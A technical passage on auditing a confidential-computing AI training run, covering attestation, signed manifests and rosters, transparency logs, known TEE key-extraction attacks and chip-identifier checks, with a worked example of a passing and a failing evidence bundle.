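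If signing requires 171 of the 256 training nodes, resharing also requires 171. Each of these sends a private value to the 255 other nodes, for a total of 43,605 messages, and every node receives about 0.9 MB of published values. Coordinating the nodes is again harder than transmitting the data.

With individual keys, the operator adds one roster entry and collects 256 signatures. Resharing doesn't avoid this work, because the nodes first need a new roster to identify the machine that should get a share. Resharing makes more sense for the five-member signing committee, where three old members send 12 private messages and customers can keep using the same public key.

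### Repeating attestation

A roster entry shows that a node passed its checks when it joined, which may have been weeks ago. Manifold Labs' cloud platform, described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, repeats attestation about every 72 minutes. If any check fails, the platform marks the node offline and moves its work to other machines.

At this interval, the example's 256 nodes would produce 256,000 CPU reports in 50 days. On AMD processors, the reports would take up about 303 MB, which is more than all the Ed25519 signatures on the checkpoints but still very little.

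Repeated reports can show that a VM is still running, that its GPUs are still in confidential mode and that its firmware is recent enough. Like the first report, they reveal little about whether an attacker has changed the program since startup. The reports could also include the latest manifest's hash, as suggested for the final checkpoint. Doing this at every fifth checkpoint, or every 75 minutes, would extend the protection against stolen node keys to the rest of the run.

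A node that fails to answer can leave the roster as if it had crashed. A failed security check is more serious, because the node may have been unsafe since it last passed. The operator should then resume from a checkpoint saved before the last passed check, which may discard more than an hour of training.

A newly discovered firmware flaw can affect all 256 nodes. If they all restart together, every key disappears and the run has to continue as a new job. The operator can avoid this by updating 32 nodes at a time. For each of the eight roster changes, 224 old members can then sign, which is above the threshold of 192.

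## Verifying a finished run

The example run ends after 50 days, at step 432,000. The hospital that ordered the model receives a bundle of evidence and the final checkpoint, which for a trillion parameters is 64 files totalling 16 TB. The hospital's auditor, who has never had access to the cluster, must decide from the checkpoint and the evidence whether the model came from the promised run. No standard bundle for this purpose seems to exist, so the one described here is based on the procedures worked out for the example.

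### What the bundle contains

Suppose the roster changed 24 times. In 20 cases a new server replaced a broken one, and in the other four a VM restarted on the same server and generated a new key. The run therefore had 25 rosters and 280 node keys on 276 servers.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Job description and its random number | 1 | Recomputing the job identifier |
| Source code and build instructions for the image | 1 | Recomputing the measurement |
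| CPU reports with certificate chains | 280 | Linking each node key to a processor and an image |
| GPU reports with certificate chains | 2,240 | Identifying each node's GPUs and their firmware |
| Revocation lists and reference values for firmware | 1 set per roster | Judging the hardware as of the time of the run |
| Rosters and the signatures on them | 25 and 6,400 | Showing which keys belonged to the job, and when |
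| Manifests | 4,800 | Linking the final checkpoint to all earlier ones |
| Signatures on each manifest | up to 256 | Applying the signing policy |
| Closing statement with signatures | 1 | Fixing the end of the chain |
| Receipts from a public log | 1 per roster and manifest | Dating the evidence |

All of this comes from the operator, so the auditor needs three things from other sources: the root certificates of AMD and NVIDIA, the source code the hospital has reviewed, and the job identifier, which the developer should have sent to the hospital before launch. The identifier also fixes the signing policy.

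The hospital also needs the same files that the nodes hashed. Many developers would deliver only the weights, which are 2 TB in 16-bit form, and keep the optimizer data. If each shard file contains both, the hospital cannot recompute any of the hashes. The image should therefore save weights and optimizer data in separate files, each with its own manifest entry. If the developer later compresses or fine-tunes the model, that step needs its own attested record, such as the ones Atlas produces.

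### File formats with several signatures

Existing formats for signing software can hold much of this evidence. The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) is a small text file containing some content, a label for its type and a list of signatures. Each signature also covers the label, so nobody can pass off a signed roster as a signed manifest. The list can be any length. A list of all 256 node signatures on a manifest would take up about 45 KB, compared with 16 KB in binary form.

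DSSE also defines a threshold check, in which the verifier has n trusted keys and accepts the content if at least t different ones have signed it. Running the check once on all 256 keys is the plain counting rule, which can pass even if some shards have no signer. The auditor can instead run the check 64 times on the same envelope, once per shard, with the keys of that shard's four holders and a threshold of two or three.

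in-toto, a framework for recording how software was made, can express such a rule directly. A signed file called a layout lists the steps of a process, the keys that may sign for each step and the number of matching records each step needs. The example would need 64 steps, one per shard, with four keys each. A new roster would require a new layout, because the keys change. Layouts also have an expiry date, which the developer should set decades ahead if the evidence has to last.

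A simpler in-toto format, the attestation, lists files with their hashes and adds claims about them. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose using it for claims about a model's training data, code, software environment and accelerators, and signing those claims through Sigstore, a public signing service. A manifest fits this format well, with the 64 shards as the files and the job identifier, epoch, step and roster hash as the claims.

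OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, combines these parts for AI models. It hashes every file of a model, lists the hashes in an in-toto statement and stores the signed statement in a Sigstore bundle. The bundle allows only one signature per envelope, which is enough for a coordinator or a signing committee with a threshold key, but 256 node signatures would need 256 bundles or a separate DSSE file. None of these formats defines how to store a roster or check attestation reports, so the operator has to attach the roster and reports as extra files.

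### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can extend but not secretly change. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single top hash covers the whole list. To prove that an entry is on the list, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. In a log with a billion entries, that takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The operator also signs and dates the top hash. Independent witnesses compare successive top hashes, so the operator can't remove an entry or show different people different lists without detection.

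For the example run, the hash of each roster and manifest should go into the log as soon as the nodes have signed it. The entry shows that the document existed by the date it was logged. Someone who steals the keys a year later can still sign a false manifest, but it will have no entry from the time of the run. The log can also expose an operator who prepares two versions of the run and delivers the more convenient one, if the entries include the job identifier and somebody searches for it.

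A log entry shows only that a document existed, since anyone can log the hash of a false manifest. The auditor still has to check everything in the bundle.

### The checks in order

The order of the checks matters because each one relies on keys or values that earlier ones confirmed. For example, a valid signature on the manifest means little until the auditor knows whose key made it.

1. The auditor follows each CPU report's certificate chain to AMD's root certificate, consults the revocation list and verifies the signature on the report. The GPU reports go through the same checks with NVIDIA's root certificate.
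2. The auditor compares each report's firmware version with the lowest acceptable one and confirms that debug mode, which gives the host access to a VM's memory, was off.
3. The auditor builds the training image from source and compares its measurement with the one in all 280 CPU reports.
4. The auditor recomputes the job identifier, and then the report data for every roster entry.
5. The auditor follows the rosters from epoch 1 to epoch 25. Each must contain the previous roster's hash and start from a signed checkpoint. It also needs signatures from all its members and from at least 192 members of the previous roster.
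6. The auditor verifies the signatures on the final manifest and the closing statement, and counts the signers for each shard.
7. The auditor hashes the 64 files and compares the results with the manifest. Reading 16 TB takes far longer than checking signatures, so this comes last.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, give detailed instructions for checking AMD reports. They warn against downloading the root certificate for every check, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. They also note that the third check works only if the build is reproducible to the last byte, because even a timestamp in one program can change the measurement.

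The GPU checks rely more on the manufacturer. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), five certificates connect an H100's report to NVIDIA's root, and the verifier checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. The report has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with reference values signed by NVIDIA. Most of the underlying software is closed, so an auditor cannot rebuild it and has to trust these values.

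| Check | What a failure looks like | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | A chain doesn't lead to the root, or a signature is invalid | A missing or damaged file, or a forged report |
| Firmware and settings | An old version, debug mode, or an unknown GPU measurement | A missed update, missing reference values, or a node whose memory the host could read |
| Measurement | The rebuilt image has a different measurement | A build that isn't reproducible, or altered code |
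| Job identifier | A recomputed hash doesn't match the report data | The wrong job description, or a node from another run |
| Roster chain | A gap, too few signatures, or two successors to one roster | A lost file, or a run that someone split or secretly restarted |
| Signing policy | A shard has too few signers | Nodes that crashed, or nodes that refused to sign a false hash |
| Shard hashes | A file's hash isn't in the manifest | A damaged download, a converted file, or replaced weights |

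The number of affected nodes often helps distinguish a mistake from an attack. If all 280 measurements differ from the rebuilt image but match each other, the auditor's compiler is a likely cause. If 279 match the rebuilt image and one differs, that node ran something else.

For such cases, Tan and colleagues have designed but not yet tested a system that can allow an artifact, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplies the missing evidence. A lost certificate or a shard with too few signers would lead to quarantine, and the operator could send what is missing. Two signed successors to the same roster would lead to a block, because no additional file could resolve the conflict.

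### Counterfeit nodes

All these checks depend on only genuine processors being able to sign attestation reports. Someone who has extracted a processor's signing key can write a report for a VM that never existed, with the right measurement, the right job identifier and a node key from an ordinary computer. The signature on that report is valid, so a run with 256 valid reports may have used fewer than 256 confidential machines.

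#### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires a device costing under $1,000 to build and physical access to a server, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The researchers reported extracting attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025). They also showed that such keys undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which depends on the confidential VM.

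*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the attack exposed the key that certifies a server's attestations on Intel TDX, while on AMD it reopened a way to infer data from encrypted memory.

Both companies declined to treat this as a flaw in their products. Intel (2025) excluded physical attacks of this type from the protection it promises, as it had done for two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, for the same reason. This exclusion is a serious gap for a verifier who distrusts the operator, since the operator usually has physical access.

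Two attacks published in 2026 used only software. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one of them, Fabricked, in April. It lets a malicious host read a confidential VM's memory and forge AMD attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD fixed the flaw in firmware, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest safe firmware value for each processor series, such as 5 for the EPYC 9005. An auditor can reject any report with a value below the minimum for its processor series.

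*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that a minimum firmware version can't guard against. It extracts a root secret from EPYC 7003 chips, the first generation with SEV-SNP. A chip derives its signing keys for all firmware versions from this secret, so anyone who steals it can forge a report that lists any version. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls this a legacy attack, mitigated in 2021, that doesn't work on modern firmware. But an update can't protect a secret that someone has already copied. The simplest precaution is to reject the whole EPYC 7003 series.

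AMD does sometimes fix problems outside its stated limits. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) described updates against an attack that requires physical access. It also lists a flag for the fix in the attestation report, which auditors can check.

#### What a chip identifier can limit

An extracted key is less useful to a thief if the auditor can see which chip it belongs to. On AMD processors, the usual signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which is different for every chip and firmware version. Its certificate contains an identifier for the chip. A thief with one VCEK can write any number of reports, but they all trace to the same identifier. If the auditor requires 256 different identifiers in every epoch, one stolen key can stand in for only one node.

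The auditor should compare chip identifiers, not VCEKs, because a chip gets a new VCEK with each firmware update. The rule should apply within an epoch, not across the whole run, because a VM can legitimately restart on the same server with a new node key and the same chip identifier.

Cloud providers can use a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), to avoid revealing which chip a customer is using. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) defines it as unique to a provider and a firmware version. Its certificate identifies the provider but not the chip. The IETF draft explains that each processor decrypts a copy of the key made for that device, then stores the key. A thief who extracts it from one machine could therefore forge reports for any number of machines at that provider, and an auditor could not find duplicates. Asad and colleagues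 consider the VLEK and VCEK equivalent except that only the VCEK identifies the chip, which an auditor needs in order to detect counterfeit nodes.

Intel's counterpart is the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the keys that sign TDX reports. The *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* describes it as unique to a processor package or a "platform instance", meaning a server with several processors. Such a server must register before Intel issues certificates for it, and Intel then returns one identifier for the whole machine. Two nodes with the same identifier are therefore on the same server, or at least one is counterfeit.

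| Signing key | What the certificate identifies | Nodes per epoch from one stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| AMD VCEK | One chip | 1 |
| AMD VLEK | One cloud provider | Any number |
| Intel PCK | One processor or one server | 1 |

The last column assumes that the auditor rejects duplicates. In the opening example, the company with 56 ordinary servers would then have to extract 56 keys instead of one. This doesn't make the run safe, because one counterfeit node is enough to corrupt the model.

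GPU identifiers also make nodes harder to counterfeit. Every NVIDIA GPU has its own identity certificate, so 256 nodes with eight GPUs each should have 2,048 different certificates. A counterfeit node would need eight real GPUs that no other node uses. But the operator can install real GPUs in an ordinary server, so this check limits the number of counterfeit nodes without proving that any particular node is genuine.

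#### Approved hardware and known data centres

The hospital can also ask for a list of approved chips before the run. The data centre would record the identifier of every server when it arrives, and the job description would include the hash of the list. This excludes a chip that someone bought second-hand and attacked at home, but not a key that the operator extracted from a machine on the list.

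A list of stolen keys is also useful, and auditors may have to keep it themselves because AMD's revocation list appears unable to revoke the certificate of a single chip. Standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, but AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. AMD's list does appear able to revoke the key that signs certificates for a whole product line.

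The manufacturers' guarantees exclude physical attacks, so it matters who guards the servers. Asad and colleagues state that C8s relies on the company housing the machines not to attack them. But that company often also runs the hypervisor, which C8s treats as hostile. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, which describes Manifold Labs' platform, makes the less plausible assumption that an attacker with full physical control of the machine cannot forge an attestation. TEE.fail showed that physical access to a TDX server can let an attacker forge attestations.

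That platform's key service also records each VM's internet address at the first successful attestation, and later requests must come from the same address. This makes it harder to move a VM, but an address doesn't show which building a machine is in, and traffic can pass through another computer.

Other efforts try to establish where the servers are. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of confidential-computing companies, links hardware identifiers to data centres that its members have checked. Another design, Data Center Execution Assurance, combines the VM's report with one from the server's TPM, a separate security chip that a cloud provider can recognise as its own. Both approaches help a hospital that trusts the data centre but not the AI developer, though a regulator who trusts neither would have to send inspectors.

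### Checking the evidence years later

A hospital may need to prove where its model came from long after the run, for example in a lawsuit. By then, some certificates will have expired. AMD's root and intermediate certificates are valid for 25 years, but a VCEK certificate for only seven. AMD generates each VCEK certificate on request and doesn't store it. If AMD's service still exists in 2036, the auditor could request a new certificate for the same key, but its validity would start in 2036, ten years after the report, so software that compares the dates would reject it. It is safer to save the original certificate and use the log entry to show that the report existed while the certificate was valid.

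To check a TDX report, a verifier also needs Intel's current firmware information and revocation lists, which expire sooner, 30 days after download. A 50-day run on Intel servers therefore needs at least two sets. The operator should save a new set at every roster change, along with NVIDIA's signed reference values and its dated responses about revoked certificates. The archive must also include the source code, compiler and libraries, since some of them may no longer be online when someone tries to rebuild the image.

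The enrolment service can also let an auditor verify later that its challenges were new, which the saved reports alone do not prove. It can compute each challenge from its own random number and a public random value that appeared minutes before, such as the hash of the latest block in a blockchain. Even decades later, an auditor can then confirm that the report was made after that value appeared and no later than the date of its log entry.

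Firmware that was acceptable during the run may turn out to be unsafe. AMD released its first fixes for Fabricked in November 2025 and disclosed the flaw in April 2026. An auditor who examines a run from October 2025 will find that every node had vulnerable firmware, through no fault of the operator. The auditor should judge such a run by both the rules in force at the time and current knowledge. The run passes under those rules, but the reports no longer exclude an attack by the host, so the auditor has to decide how likely it is that the operator knew of the flaw before AMD disclosed it.

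A dated log entry helps detect forged reports only if the signing key was extracted after the run. Someone who already had the key could log a forged report at the time of the run, so its date would be genuine.

### One bundle that passes and one that fails

Suppose the example run used EPYC 9005 processors and the hospital's auditor goes through the bundle in order. All 280 CPU reports and 2,240 GPU reports lead to the right root certificates. The AMD firmware value is 5 or higher everywhere, and debug mode was off. The image built from source has the measurement e5d2…0f91, which matches every report. The job identifier is 7c1e…40a9, which the developer had sent to the hospital before the launch.

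The 280 node keys belong to 276 different chips. Four chips appear with two keys each, but never in the same epoch, and the rosters record a restart each time. The 25 rosters form an unbroken chain, with 255 signatures from old members at each change.

The final manifest has 253 valid signatures. Nodes 9, 70 and 200 did not sign. They hold different shards (9, 6 and 8), so each of these shards still has three signers, as the policy requires for the final checkpoint. The closing statement names this manifest, and both have log entries from the last day of the run. All 64 file hashes match, and the auditor accepts the bundle.

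The auditor finds one difference in the second bundle. Node 104, which joined in epoch 12 as a replacement, has the same chip identifier (5b19…e0c7) as node 40, which has been on the roster since epoch 1. Every signature is valid and every other check passes.

The auditor first looks for a harmless explanation. The report data matches node 104's key, so nobody attached the wrong report to that node. The operator also didn't split one server into two VMs. A server in this run has only eight GPUs, so each VM would have about four, but the GPU reports show two sets of eight and no GPU appears twice. The two nodes therefore can't both be where their reports place them. Coincidence is not a realistic explanation either, because the identifiers on these processors are 8-byte random numbers and the chance that any two of 276 match is about 1 in 500 trillion.

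The most likely remaining explanation is that someone extracted the chip's key. The auditor can't tell which of the two nodes is genuine, if either is. Both hold shard 40, so one stolen chip key could have produced both signatures that an ordinary checkpoint needs for that shard. If the auditor disregards both nodes, the only signers left are nodes 168 and 232, and the final checkpoint needs three.

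Even a third signer would not make the model trustworthy, because a counterfeit node could have corrupted the gradients at every step since epoch 12. The operator might offer to resume from the last checkpoint of epoch 11, before node 104 joined. That is acceptable only if the key was still secret then, and the bundle contains no evidence of when it leaked. The doubtful chip has been on every roster, so unless the operator can show that the key was still secret at that checkpoint, the hospital should insist on a new run.
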